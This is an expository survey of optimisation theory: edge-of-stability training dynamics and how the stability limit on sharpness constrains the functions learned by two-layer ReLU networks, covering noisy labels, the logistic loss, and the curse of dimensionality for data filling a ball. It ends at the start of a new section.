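In the 2021 experiments, the sharpness kept rising until it reached the limit of 2/η, which Cohen and colleagues call progressive sharpening. It then hovered at 2/η or just above, while the loss went up and down from step to step but fell over longer stretches. They named this regime the edge of stability. When they trained an image classifier with steps small enough to follow the gradient flow, the step size no longer limited the sharpness, which rose from 6.3 to a peak of about 2,228. In another run, they let the sharpness settle at 200 with η = 2/200, then cut the step size to 2/300. The sharpness immediately started rising again, which is good evidence that the step size had been limiting it.

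Sharpness rises less in networks that are very wide, shallow, or trained on easy tasks. With the cross-entropy loss, which is standard for classification, it typically drops at the end of training.

Why doesn't training diverge once the sharpness passes 2/η? Damian and colleagues answered this in 2023 by expanding the loss to third order. Suppose the parameters oscillate around a point w̄ along the sharpest direction u, with displacement x, and let S be the sharpness. The gradient at w̄ + xu is approximately

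∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w̄).

The middle term changes sign with x and averages out over the oscillation. The last term doesn't average out, because x² is never negative, so on average gradient descent also moves in the direction that lowers S. This effect grows with the oscillation, and once S falls below 2/η the oscillation shrinks again. Cohen and colleagues, in their work on central flows, turned this argument into a differential equation for the averaged path, which predicts long training runs accurately. They leave open why the sharpness tends to rise. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) instead derives the threshold from a function of two consecutive parameter settings.

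Most training uses small batches of examples, and the sharpness alone then doesn't determine stability, because the curvature also varies from batch to batch. Smaller batches tend to keep the sharpness lower. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives a formula for this reduction, which grows with the step size and shrinks as the batch grows.

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, therefore tested stability by simulation. At each moment they checked, they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation. They always found slight negative curvature, which would make the approximation diverge at any step size, so they corrected for it. They then simulated training at step sizes around the actual one. If a small increase made the simulated parameters diverge, they counted the model as being at the edge of stability. They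 checked over 3,000 moments in more than 100 pretraining runs, with language models of 43 to 787 million parameters. The edge of stability was common, but it was absent when the batch was too small, and it did not return after a large enough cut in the step size. Pretraining usually ends with such a cut, so a finished model may be well inside the stable region, and a bound based on its final step size is then loose.

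### From flat parameters to a smooth function

For two-layer ReLU networks with a single input number, Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, translated the limit on sharpness into a statement about the function. If f fits every label, has no knot exactly at a training input, and is stable for step size η, then

∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − 1/2.

A knot contributes the size of its slope change multiplied by the value of g there, so the integral is a weighted version of the total slope change. The weight function g is zero outside the range of the training inputs. Inside it, g(x) is the smaller of

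g⁺(x) = P(X > x)² · E[X − x | X > x] · √(1 + E[X | X > x]²) and

g⁻(x) = P(X < x)² · E[x − X | X < x] · √(1 + E[X | X < x]²).

Here X is a training input picked uniformly at random, so P(X > x) is the share of inputs to the right of x, and the two expectations are averages over those inputs.

These factors come from a short calculation. At an exact fit, the Hessian of the loss is the average of ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ over the training set, and its largest eigenvalue is at least the squared length of the average gradient. The entry of that gradient for the output bias is 1. A unit that is active to the right of its knot at x contributes two further parts:

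- For the output weight v, the average derivative is the unit's average output, which has size |w| · P(X > x) · E[X − x | X > x].
- For w and b together, the average derivatives have length |v| · P(X > x) · √(1 + E[X | X > x]²).

The squares of two numbers add up to at least twice their product. The unit therefore contributes at least 2|v||w|g⁺(x), and |v||w| is the size of the slope change it produces. A unit active to the left contributes g⁻(x) in the same way. The function does not reveal which way its units face, so the theorem uses the smaller of the two weights. Adding up the units gives

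sharpness ≥ 1 + 2 ∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx,

and combining this with sharpness ≤ 2/η proves the theorem.

The first factor is the unit's activation rate, P(X > x), squared because it appears in both parts of the calculation. A unit active on one example in a hundred has little effect on the average loss, so it can make a steep kink without adding much sharpness. The second factor is the average distance from the knot to the inputs on the active side, which determines how large the unit's output is there. The third reflects how strongly the output responds to changes in w and b, and it grows as the active inputs move away from zero.

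The first two factors both become small at the edge of the data. Just inside the largest input, a unit facing right is active on one example out of n, so P(X > x)² is 1/n², and the distance to that example goes to zero as the kink approaches it. Beyond the largest input, the unit is zero at every example, so the loss does not depend on it. For a large sample spread evenly over [−1, 1], g is about 0.14 at the centre and 0.00017 at x = 0.9, so a kink at 0.9 can be about 800 times as sharp as one at the centre for the same contribution. Liang and colleagues extended g to inputs with several coordinates, where it also depends on the direction of the kink.

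Experiments by Mulayoff and colleagues fit this pattern. They trained a network until it was near a minimum, then tripled the step size. The loss jumped, and training ended at a different minimum with a smoother function. When they trained from the same initialisation with different step sizes, the final sharpness matched 2/η, and larger steps gave functions that bent less, especially near the centre of the data. The function from the largest step was flat in the middle but still had considerable bends outside the range of the inputs, where g is zero.

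### The five points with large steps

The inputs are again −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with labels 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0. The tent has knots at three of the inputs, which the theorem does not allow, so we move the knots slightly and adjust the slopes so that the function still fits the data. The direction we move them matters because g jumps when a knot crosses an input.

With the tent's top knot just to the right of 0, two of the five inputs lie to its right. Their mean is 1.5 and their average distance from the knot is also 1.5, so g = 0.16 × 1.5 × √3.25 ≈ 0.433. The slope changes by 2 at this knot, so it contributes 0.865. With the outer knots just outside −1 and 1, each has one input on its outer side, so g = 0.04 × 1 × √5 ≈ 0.089. The slope changes by 1 at each outer knot, so each contributes 0.089. The three contributions add up to 1.04. The theorem requires 1/η − 1/2 to be at least this large,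 which excludes the tent for η above 0.65.

| Function | Weighted curvature | Excluded for η above |
|---|---|---|
| Tent, outer knots just outside ±1 | 1.04 | 0.65 |
| Tent, outer knots just inside ±1 | 1.15 | 0.60 |
| Rounded hump | 1.33 | 0.55 |
| Needle | 16.7 | 0.058 |
| Tent with its peak at x = 1 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The last row uses the labels 0, 0, 0, 1 and 0, which move the same peak one place to the right. Its left knot is now at the centre and contributes 0.433, the top knot contributes 0.179, and the right knot, at the last input, contributes nothing. So the same peak remains possible with larger steps when it is closer to the edge of the data.

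For the original labels, every interpolator has a weighted curvature of at least 1.04. Moving an outer knot further out, for example, lowers g but requires a larger slope change, and the two effects cancel exactly. With η above 0.65, gradient descent therefore cannot settle at any exact fit whose knots avoid the inputs. It must either keep moving or settle at a function with some training error.

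The theorem does not guarantee that the tent is stable below 0.65, because the calculation gives only a lower bound on the sharpness. But one can check this case directly. Written as

1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x) + max(0, x − 1) + max(0, −x − 1),

with the knots shifted slightly outwards and the weights suitably balanced, the tent has a sharpness of about 3.8. It is therefore stable for step sizes up to about 0.52. Between 0.52 and 0.65, neither calculation settles the question.

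A separate theorem by Mulayoff and colleagues covers knots that lie exactly on inputs, but it adds a term to the right-hand side. This term is small when there are many examples and few surplus units. With five examples it exceeds 5, so the theorem does not rule out even the exact tent. Liang and colleagues point out that gradient descent from a random start has probability zero of landing exactly on parameters that put knots on inputs.

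Stability is only a necessary condition, so it does not identify the function that training reaches. At η = 0.3, the theorem rules out the needle but not the tent or the hump. The condition excludes even less in the kernel regime, where the step size has to shrink in proportion to 1/K as the number of units K grows. This makes 1/η − 1/2 grow with K, and for large enough K the condition allows any given interpolator.

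Unlike the penalties for small steps and smallest weights, g depends on how often each input occurs. If the two outermost examples appear three times each, the limit for fitting the five labels exactly drops from 0.65 to 0.42, because the units that form the peak are active on a larger share of the data. If instead the middle example appears six times, the limit rises to 1.31. In the kernel regime, neither change would affect the final function.

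The limit also depends on the position of the origin. Moving all five inputs ten units to the right lowers it to 0.18, although the shape to be learned is the same. The third factor in g causes this, because a small change in w changes the output more when the inputs are large. Penalising the biases also made the solution depend on the origin, but in that case the shift weakened the preference among functions rather than tightening the restriction on all of them.

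### The rescaling objection

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) raised a well-known objection to any link between flatness and good predictions. It showed that rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can make its minimum arbitrarily sharper while the network still computes the same function. Rescaling one of the tent's units by ten, for example, raised the sharpness from below 15 to at least 280 without changing any predictions. How, then, can sharpness limit the function?

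Rescaling can raise the sharpness without limit, but it cannot lower it below a bound that depends on f. Rescaling a unit by ten makes one of its two contributions ten times as large and the other a tenth as large. Their product stays the same, so the sum of their squares cannot fall below twice that product. The lower bound 1 + 2∫|f″|g therefore holds for every parameter setting that computes f, including the flattest. The bound is about 3.1 for the tent and 34 for the needle.

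Dinh and colleagues are still right that high sharpness does not imply a rough function, because a network with badly balanced weights can be just as sharp while computing a smooth one. Comparing the sharpness of two trained networks is therefore a poor way to judge which has learned the smoother function. The theorem shows only that low sharpness limits how much the function bends, and only where g is not close to zero.

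### Noisy labels

So far the network has fitted every label exactly. When labels contain random errors, an exact fit also fits the errors, and large steps prevent this. In *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (2024), Qiao, Zhang and colleagues considered n evenly spaced inputs whose labels are pure Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Neighbouring inputs are about 1/n apart and their labels differ by about σ, so the slopes between them are of order σn. Most of the n inputs need a change in slope of that size, so the changes add up to order σn². Qiao, Zhang and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every interpolator has a weighted curvature of this order. Gradient descent therefore cannot settle at an exact fit, however many units the network has, unless the step size is as small as 1/n², up to a constant that depends on the noise.

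This means that a useful theorem has to cover networks that do not fit the labels. The Hessian then has a second part, in which each example's error multiplies the second derivatives of the network's output. For a two-layer ReLU network these second derivatives are easy to control, because they only link a unit's output weight to its own input weight and bias. Qiao and colleagues showed that for inputs between −M and M, with M at least 1, the bound becomes

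∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − 1/2 + M√(2L),

where L is the training loss. With noise of size σ and a network that has trained reasonably well, the extra term is of order σM, up to logarithmic factors. The limit on bending is therefore looser than for an exact fit, but it does not grow with the number of units.

Limiting how much a function can bend also limits how much of the noise it can follow. Qiao and colleagues studied an interval where g stays above a fixed constant, such as the middle two-thirds of the range when the inputs are evenly spread. On this interval, the generalisation gap of every stable solution shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/5). If the true function also has a bounded total slope change, the mean squared error against it is at most of order n^(−4/5), ignoring logarithmic factors. No method can achieve a better worst-case rate for such functions.

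Donoho and Johnstone showed in 1998 that no method whose predictions are linear in the labels, including networks in the kernel regime, can do better than n^(−3/4) on the same class. Qiao and colleagues give the limit as n^(−2/3), but smoothing splines are also linear in the labels and reach the faster rate n^(−3/4). Cutting the error to a tenth takes about 18 times as much data at n^(−4/5) and about 22 times as much at n^(−3/4). Jin and Montúfar derived a rate of n^(−4/5) for early stopping in the kernel regime, which is consistent with the n^(−3/4) limit because they assumed a target with two continuous derivatives. The class here includes functions with corners, such as the tent, which kernel methods handle less well.

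The n^(−4/5) result also assumes that the trained network fits the noisy labels in the interval at least as well as the true function does. Qiao and colleagues did not prove that gradient descent achieves this, but in their experiments it did for a wide range of step sizes. The assumption must fail when the step size is too large, because every stable function then bends less than the true one. They found that the error was lowest at an intermediate step size. Smaller steps let the network follow the noise, and larger ones smoothed away part of the signal.

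### Errors near the ends of the range

The interior result leaves out the inputs near the edges, where stability is least restrictive. Liang and colleagues covered the whole range, for inputs drawn uniformly at random from [−1, 1]. They proved that the mean squared error of a stable solution is at most of order n^(−4/11), under the stricter assumption that the network fits each label at least as closely as the true function does. They also proved that no method can guarantee a better rate than n^(−1/2) for functions satisfying the weighted bound. The true rate is still unknown, but cutting the error to a tenth takes at least 100 times as much data, and about 560 times as much if the upper bound is the true rate.

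A rough calculation shows how the ends can cause an error of order n^(−1/2). The outermost strip of width 1/√n contains roughly √n inputs, spaced about 1/n apart. If a function swings up and down by a fixed amount between neighbouring inputs in this strip, each slope change is of order n, and together they come to order n^(3/2). But g falls off as the cube of the distance to the edge, so in this strip it is at most of order n^(−3/2). The weighted curvature therefore stays bounded as n grows, and the stability bound does not prevent the network from fitting the noise at every input in the strip. Fitting that noise adds an error of order n^(−1/2) to the average, because the strip holds about 1/√n of the data.

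The count shows what the bound allows, and training may do better. Still, the count means the guarantee for the interior does not extend to predictions near the smallest and largest inputs, let alone beyond them.

### Logistic loss: flat and overconfident

These results all rely on the squared loss, whose second derivative with respect to the prediction is always 1. Classifiers usually train with the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−yf(x))), where y is −1 or 1. Its second derivative is at most 1/4 and falls roughly as e^(−|f(x)|), so a confident prediction adds almost no curvature to the loss, whether or not the function is smooth.

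*Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (Qiao and Wang, 2025) uses this to construct flat solutions that overfit as badly as possible. It takes n evenly spaced inputs with arbitrary labels and a network that outputs γ at every input labelled 1 and −γ at every input labelled −1, with nearly straight segments in between. With suitable parameters, the sharpness is at most of order (n²γ + 1)e^(−γ). For n = 100, this expression is about 4.5 when γ = 10 and 0.0004 when γ = 20. Making the network more confident therefore makes the solution flatter but the function rougher, and for large enough γ the solution is stable at any given step size. Under the squared loss, the same zigzag function would have very high sharpness.

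Such solutions are plausible, because gradient flow drives the weights towards infinity once it has classified every example correctly. But in Qiao and Wang's experiments, gradient descent with a constant step size did not end at such solutions. They trained networks of 400 units on 80 to 400 examples, with labels drawn at random according to probabilities that followed a tent-shaped function. Large steps again gave simpler functions than small steps did.

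To explain this, Qiao and Wang looked at the examples the network is uncertain about, those where |f(xᵢ)| is at most a threshold γ. These examples still contribute curvature to the loss. They proved a limit on bending like the one for the squared loss, but with a weight function computed from the uncertain examples alone. The weight is zero to the left of the first uncertain example and to the right of the last, so the function can bend freely there. Between them, the theorem limits bending even where some predictions are confident. Raising γ includes more examples but weakens the limit by a factor that grows roughly as e^γ, from about 5 at γ = 1 to 150 at γ = 5. If the network is confident everywhere, no examples remain and the theorem gives no guarantee.

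To rule out that case, Qiao and Wang had to assume that the network's expected loss approaches the best possible value as n grows, however slowly. The network's uncertain region must then be close to the true one, where the labels really are unpredictable. Well inside the range this region spans, the excess loss shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/5), provided the network also fits the labels there at least as well as the true function does. The assumption holds, for example, if the network fits the training labels at least as well as the true function and its weights grow more slowly than n. That was the case in their experiments, but they did not prove that gradient descent keeps the weights that small.

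## Data filling a ball: flat solutions and the curse of dimensionality

When the inputs lie on a line, training with large steps keeps the learned function smooth in the middle of the data and leaves it unconstrained only near the two ends. In several dimensions, the boundary of the data is a surface, and most of the data can lie close to it. When the inputs spread evenly through a ball, stability under large steps constrains the network much less, and the amount of data needed to guarantee good predictions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which statisticians call the curse of dimensionality. The known guarantees for small-weight solutions avoid this growth, so a flat solution and a small-weight solution can behave very differently on the same data.

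### From knots to hyperplanes

With d input coordinates, the unit max(0, w·x − b) bends along the hyperplane w·x = b, which is a line in the plane and a flat sheet in three-dimensional space. If each w is rescaled to length one and the scale moves into the coefficient, the network becomes

f(x) = a₁·max(0, u₁·x − t₁) + … + a_K·max(0, u_K·x − t_K) + c·x + c₀.

The unit vector u is perpendicular to the kink, t is the signed distance of the kink from the origin, and a is the change in slope across it. The linear part c·x + c₀ includes any unit whose boundary does not cross the region of interest, because such a unit is either zero or linear there.

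On a line, f″ has one spike at each knot, so we can read the units directly from it. In several dimensions, the counterpart of f″ is the Laplacian Δf, the sum of the second derivatives along the coordinate axes. It is zero on the flat pieces and concentrates on the kinks, with the same strength a all along a unit's hyperplane. But these hyperplanes cross each other, and recovering the list of units from f requires one more tool.

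### The Radon transform

The Radon transform of a function h assigns to each hyperplane the integral of h over it:

Rh(u, t) = ∫ h(x) dx over all x with u·x = t.

A CT scanner measures integrals of this kind. Each X-ray beam crosses a slice of the body along a line, and how much it weakens gives the total density along that line. We can plot these totals with the direction u on one axis and the offset t on the other. A dense spot at x₀ contributes to every line through it, so it appears in the plot as a sine wave, t = u·x₀, which is why the plot is called a sinogram. Each line through the slice corresponds to a single point in the plot (or two, since (u, t) and (−u, −t) describe the same line).

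A ReLU unit bends along one hyperplane, so it appears as one dot in such a plot, and a finite network is a set of dots with sizes |a|. Each training input x is the wave t = u·x in the same plot. A unit is active at x when u·x > t, that is, when its dot lies below that wave. Its activation rate is the share of training inputs whose waves pass above its dot.

Up to a constant factor, the expression R(−Δ)^((d+1)/2) f recovers the dots from the function. One power of the Laplacian finds the kinks. The remaining power, (d − 1)/2, undoes the blurring from integrating over hyperplanes. CT software uses the same kind of filter to reconstruct an image. When d = 1, a hyperplane is a single point, so there is no blurring and the expression is −f″.

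### The variation norm

With one-dimensional inputs, a network with the smallest possible weights has the smallest total slope change. The same rescaling argument works in any dimension. For balanced units, half the sum of the squared weights, excluding biases, equals |a₁| + … + |a_K|. The variation norm of f is the smallest value of this sum among all networks that compute f, where the linear part does not count toward the sum. If no finite network computes f, the norm is the smallest sum with which networks can approximate f arbitrarily closely.

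Ongie and colleagues proved that this norm is the total size of the dots, which is the integral of |R(−Δ)^((d+1)/2) f| over all directions and offsets. In 2021, Parhi and Nowak described it equivalently as a second-order total variation in the Radon domain. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (Ongie and Parhi, 2026) derives it from a general recipe that starts with any penalty on the parameters, assigns each function the lowest penalty among the parameter settings that compute it, and extends the result to limits of such functions. The recipe also yields the kernel norms, but no kernel gives the variation norm, because a kernel norm comes from an inner product and so adds up squares, while the variation norm adds up absolute values.

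The tent through the five points had the smallest total slope change of any interpolator, but its closest counterpart in the plane, the pyramid max(0, 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|), has an infinite variation norm. A unit's kink runs along an entire line, whereas the pyramid's edges stop at its corners. No finite two-layer network can make a kink stop partway, and increasingly accurate approximations need coefficients whose total size grows without limit.

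Smooth functions can have a finite norm in any dimension. Ongie and colleagues found smooth bumps of fixed height and radius ε whose norm grows like 1/ε regardless of dimension, as the needle's does on a line. They also proved that the norm is finite whenever all derivatives up to order d + 1 have finite integrals. This condition requires more derivatives as the dimension d grows, so a finite variation norm is a much stronger assumption about a function of 50 variables than about a function of two.

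### The weight function in several dimensions

Stability limits a weighted version of this norm, in which the price of a kink depends on its direction as well as its position. Let X be a training input picked uniformly at random, and define

g̃(u, t) = P(u·X > t)² · E[u·X − t | u·X > t] · √(1 + |E[X | u·X > t]|²).

The weight function g(u, t) is the smaller of g̃(u, t) and g̃(−u, −t), because a unit can be active on either side of its kink. The three factors mean the same as on a line, except that the distance to the kink is measured in the direction u. The weighted variation norm is the smallest possible value of |a₁|g(u₁, t₁) + … + |a_K|g(u_K, t_K).

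With just two training inputs, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the formula gives g(u, t) = 0.35·(|u₁| − |t|) when |t| is below |u₁|, and zero otherwise. A vertical kink halfway between the inputs has the largest penalty, 0.35. A horizontal kink has no penalty wherever it lies, since the inputs do not vary in the vertical direction.

Nacson and colleagues proved that a stable interpolator with no kink through a training input has a weighted norm of at most 1/η − 1/2, the same bound as for inputs on a line. They also translated this result from the plot of hyperplanes back into ordinary space, where it becomes an upper bound on ∫ |Δf(x)| ρ(x) dx. Here ρ is the function whose Radon transform is g. Although ρ can be negative in places, its integral over any hyperplane is never negative, so no kink can lower the total.

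Stable two-layer networks provably cannot approximate the pyramid at any fixed step size. Its weighted norm is also infinite if it sits strictly inside the region the training inputs span. In odd dimensions, it is also proven that for any sufficiently smooth function that fits the data, there is a fixed step size at which stable networks can approximate it arbitrarily closely.

Liang and colleagues removed the requirement that the network fit every label. For inputs within distance R of the origin, every stable solution satisfies

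weighted norm of f ≤ 1/η − 1/2 + (R + 1)√(2L),

where L is the training loss. As on a line, the last term allows for training errors. Take the unit ball, noise of standard deviation 1 and η = 0.9. A network that has learned the true function and none of the noise has 2L ≈ 1, so its weighted norm can be as large as 2.6. A network that fits every noisy label has L = 0 and a limit of 0.61. Overfitting thus faces the tighter limit, which on a line is enough to prevent it unless the steps are tiny. In high dimensions it is not enough, because there are so many places where a kink is nearly free.

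### Why kinks near the surface are nearly free

Suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed in the ball of radius 1. By symmetry, g depends only on |t|. A unit whose boundary is at t close to 1 is active only on a thin cap of height h = 1 − t.

The base of this cap has a radius of about √(2h), so its (d − 1)-dimensional volume is proportional to h^((d−1)/2). Multiplying by the height gives a cap volume of order h^((d+1)/2), which is also the order of the activation rate. Squaring it gives h^(d+1). The average distance from the boundary to the inputs in the cap is about 2h/(d + 3), which contributes one more power of h, and the last factor stays between 1.25 and √2. Altogether, g falls like

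(1 − |t|)^(d+2)

as the kink approaches the surface. For d = 1 this is the cube that appeared on the line.

Because of the exponent, the ratio between the penalties on a kink at the centre and one at 0.9 grows from 800 on a line to about 1.8 million in five dimensions and 15 billion in ten.

As the dimension grows, more of the data also lie near the surface of the ball, where kinks are penalized only weakly. The outermost tenth of the radius holds 10% of the inputs on a line, 41% in five dimensions, 65% in ten and 99.5% in fifty. Near the surface, a thin cap can contain one input and few or none of the others. The exponent d + 2 applies to inputs distributed uniformly in the ball; follow-up work by Liang and colleagues on data geometry treats other radial distributions.

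The stability theorem uses the g of the actual training set, whereas this calculation uses the g of the whole distribution. Liang and colleagues use the distribution's g in everything that follows to keep the analysis tractable. With 512 inputs in ten dimensions, the two functions can differ a lot, especially for caps that contain only one or two inputs.

### How much data the guarantees need

The generalisation gap of a network is the difference between its loss on the training data and its expected loss on new data. Liang and colleagues proved that, for bounded labels and networks with bounded outputs, the gap of every stable solution is at most of order n^(−1/(2d+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. Flatness therefore implies generalisation, but the bound goes to zero very slowly as n grows.

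Their proof divides the ball into a core of radius 1 − ε and a shell around it. The shell holds a share of the data proportional to ε, and the proof simply concedes that the network may be badly wrong there. In the core, every kink has a weight of at least about ε^(d+2), so the ordinary variation norm is at most the weighted norm divided by ε^(d+2). Known results for functions with a bounded variation norm then bound the core's share of the gap by

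ε^(−d(d+2)/(2d+3)) · n^(−(d+3)/(4d+6)).

A thinner shell contributes less error but weakens the bound in the core. The two contributions balance at ε = n^(−1/(2d+2)), which is also the final rate.

If the variation norm is bounded from the start, the argument does not need to discard a shell, and only the second factor above remains. Its exponent is never below 1/4, which gives the rate of about n^(−1/4) for solutions that minimise the loss plus a weight-decay penalty. Liang and colleagues take this rate from Bach (2017) and Parhi and Nowak (2023).

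Liang and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order n^(−2/(d+1)) for flat solutions. For any method of estimating the expected loss from n examples, there are labels and a stable network for which the estimate is off by at least this much. The bound requires a step size small enough for the functions in its proof to be stable. The table shows how much more data it takes to halve the gap at each rate, ignoring constants and logarithms.

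| Dimension | Data needed, lower-bound rate | Data needed, upper-bound rate | Data needed, small weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 times | 64 times | at most 16 times |
| 5 | 8 times | 4,096 times | at most 16 times |
| 10 | 45 times | 4.2 million times | at most 16 times |
| 50 | 47 million times | 5 × 10³⁰ times | at most 16 times |

The true requirement for flat solutions lies between the two middle columns, which are far apart. At d = 5, the lower bound alone does not show that flat solutions are worse than small-weight ones. It rules out a rate of n^(−1/4) only for d ≥ 8. Beyond that, the gap between flat and small-weight solutions is proved and grows exponentially with d.

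The rates for recovering a true function from noisy labels are similar. For functions with a bounded weighted norm, Liang and colleagues proved that the mean squared error of a stable solution is at most of order n^(−(d+3)/(2d²+6d+3)), provided it fits each label at least as closely as the true function does. They also proved that no method can guarantee an error of lower order than n^(−2/(d+1)) for this class. So the class is too large for any training algorithm to learn efficiently without further assumptions.

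### One tall unit on each cap

The lower bound comes from an explicit family of functions. Choose a small number ε and a direction u, and consider the cap where u·x > 1 − ε². The unit

ε^(−2)·max(0, u·x − (1 − ε²))

is zero outside the cap and rises to 1 at its outermost point. Its coefficient ε^(−2) is large, but the weight there is only (ε²)^(d+2), so the unit adds just ε^(2d+2) to the weighted norm.

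The number of such caps that fit on the surface without overlapping is of order ε^(−(d−1)), because each is about ε wide and the surface has d − 1 dimensions. We put one unit on each cap and give it a plus or minus sign. Each choice of signs gives a different function, and all of these functions have a weighted norm of order ε^(d+3), which goes to zero as the caps shrink.

We choose ε so that the average cap contains about one training input. A cap has volume of order ε^(d+1), so ε ≈ n^(−1/(d+1)). Because the inputs are random, a fixed share of the caps, roughly a third, will contain no input. The data give no information about the signs on those caps, so any method will get about half of them wrong. All the caps together take up a share of order ε² of the ball, and the function has size of order 1 on them, so even without label noise the mean squared error is of order ε² ≈ n^(−2/(d+1)).

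In ten dimensions with ε² = 0.1, each cap holds about 0.0014% of the ball, and at least 180 disjoint caps fit around it. Their centres can be the vectors with two entries of ±1/√2 and eight zeros. A unit that reaches height 1 on such a cap has a coefficient of 10. All 180 units together add about 7 × 10^(−9) to the weighted norm, roughly a hundred-millionth of the weighted norm allowed for an exact fit at η = 0.9, although their ordinary variation norm is 1,800.

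This difference separates flat solutions from small-weight ones. In the general construction, with ε chosen as above, the ordinary norm grows in proportion to n while the weighted norm shrinks slightly faster than 1/n. Weight decay penalizes a unit's coefficient equally wherever the unit's kink lies, so with a fixed limit on the ordinary norm, a unit confined to a thin enough cap cannot reach height 1.

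Ordinary bumps in the ball would not prove the same result, because a bump has to fall off in every direction, including towards the centre, and that takes kinks through the interior, where g is not small. A spike on a cap needs no extra kinks to bring it down, because a ReLU unit is zero on the inner side of its kink and the ball ends on the other. In one dimension there are only two such caps, one at each end of the interval, so the lower bound there needed a different construction.

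### Neural shattering

Bad stable functions exist, but training may not find them. Liang and colleagues tested whether it does with a linear target, which a network can represent with a weighted norm of zero. They drew 512 inputs from a ten-dimensional ball, added noise of standard deviation 1 to the labels, and trained a network of 2,048 units in two ways.

With a step size of 0.9 and no weight decay, the sharpness stayed near the stability threshold of 2.2. Each unit ended up active on at most 10% of the inputs, and the weights stayed large. The mean squared error against the noiseless target was about 1.105, close to the variance of the noise, so the network had fitted the noise almost completely. With a step size of 0.01 and weight decay of 0.1, all units remained active on much of the data, the weights stayed small, and the error was about 0.055.

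A network that outputs zero everywhere would have an error of about 0.083, because a linear function of slope 1 has a variance of 1/12 on this ball. The flat solution was therefore about 13 times worse than outputting zero, and the small-weight solution was only moderately better.

Liang and colleagues call the first outcome neural shattering, in which the units' boundaries cut the dataset into small pieces and units with large weights fit each piece separately. In this run, low activation rates rather than small coefficients kept the sharpness down. But the observed units were less extreme than those in the lower-bound construction. In ten dimensions, a boundary with 10% of uniformly distributed data on its active side is only about 0.38 of the ball's radius from the centre.

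The comparison changes both the step size and the weight decay, so it cannot separate their effects. Other runs, all in five dimensions, help a little. When Liang and colleagues varied only the step size, adjusting the number of training passes to match, larger steps left more units active on just a small part of the data. In a set of runs with less noise, large steps gave even worse predictions than small ones. The opposite happens on a line, where larger steps smooth out the noise until they start to smooth out the signal.

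They also varied the dimension at a fixed step size of 0.5. In one dimension, no unit still had its kink among the data after training, which is ideal for a linear target. By six dimensions, up to 65% of the units still had theirs there. As the dimension rose, the training loss fell but the error against the true function grew.

Another experiment measured how fast the error falls as n goes from 32 to 512. Without weight decay and with η = 0.2, the error in five dimensions fell roughly like n^(−0.1). At that rate, halving the error takes about a thousand times as much data. With weight decay and η = 0.01, the error fell faster than n^(−0.5), so four times as much data would be enough to halve it. The measured exponent of 0.1 is close to the 0.096 in the proved upper bound for d = 5, but this is weak evidence about the true rate because the experiment used few sample sizes and only one kind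 of target.

An earlier experiment by Nacson and colleagues, run for a different purpose, suggests the same conclusion. They drew 100 inputs from a 20-dimensional Gaussian distribution, drew the labels independently of the inputs, and trained networks of only 40 units with various step sizes. Gradient descent fitted these random labels with a loss below 10^(−8) and ended at the stability threshold, at minima as flat as the step size required. Larger steps also gave larger biases, as one would expect if the boundaries move away from the centre of the data.

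Yet in the same paper, Nacson and colleagues found that larger steps improved accuracy on held-out real images. They trained networks of 200 units to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using 512 images from the MNIST dataset. These images have 784 pixels each, so the number of coordinates alone does not determine whether flat solutions generalise. Images of two digits fill only a tiny part of a 784-dimensional ball, and the theorems above do not apply to them.

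A low activation rate does not prove memorising either. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) describes training at the stability threshold in which a group of similar examples pulls the parameters in the same direction, and units appear that are active mainly on that group. Such a unit may represent a feature that the group really shares, but it would have the same activation rate as a unit fitting noise. Telling the two apart also requires checking how the unit performs on new examples.

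### Interpolating with weighted norms

Mathematicians were studying weighted variation norms before anyone applied them to stability in several dimensions without exact fits. DeVore, Nowak and colleagues (2023), in *Weighted variation spaces and approximation by shallow ReLU networks*, argued that the ordinary norm ignores the shape of the region where the function is used. A unit that is active only on a sliver of the region barely affects the function there, so the norm should give it less weight. With such weights, more functions have a finite norm, yet a network of K units can approximate them with an error of order K^(−1/2−3/(2d)), the best rate known for the ordinary norm. The additional functions are therefore no harder to represent with few units, but this does not imply that they are as easy to learn from examples.

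Li, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation in Weighted Variation Spaces*, worked out how well one can learn these functions from exact labels. They consider the interpolator with the smallest weighted norm on the unit ball, where a unit whose boundary is at t has weight (1 − t)^((d+2)/4). This exponent is a quarter of the one that stability produces, so kinks near the surface still add little to the norm, but far more than they do under the stability weight.

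The error bound depends on the fill distance h, the largest distance from any point of the ball to the nearest training input. The root-mean-square error is at most of order h^(3/4) times the norm of the target. The same rate holds for any network that fits the data and has a weighted norm at most a fixed multiple of the target's, even if it is not the exact minimiser.

This rate is the best possible if every input lies at least a fixed fraction of h from the surface. The inputs then leave an empty shell at the surface, and a unit that is active only inside this shell is zero at every input, so no method can distinguish it from the zero function. Scaled to a weighted norm of 1, the unit has a root-mean-square size of order h^(3/4). Li and colleagues leave open what happens when inputs lie closer to the surface or form clusters.

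The curse of dimensionality remains even with these gentler weights and no noise. Filling a ball evenly with n points gives h of order n^(−1/d), so the squared error falls like n^(−3/(2d)). Halving it takes about 10 times as much data in five dimensions and about 11 billion times as much in fifty.

The result does not extend to the weights that stability produces. With the weight (1 − |t|)^(d+2), a unit in the empty shell can keep a weighted norm of 1 while its coefficient becomes so large that its root-mean-square size grows without limit as h shrinks. A bound on the weighted norm therefore does not prevent arbitrarily large errors near the surface. This is why the theorems of Liang and colleagues also need a bound on the function's values, which stability alone does not provide.

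## Data moving towards a sphere: from shared features to memorising

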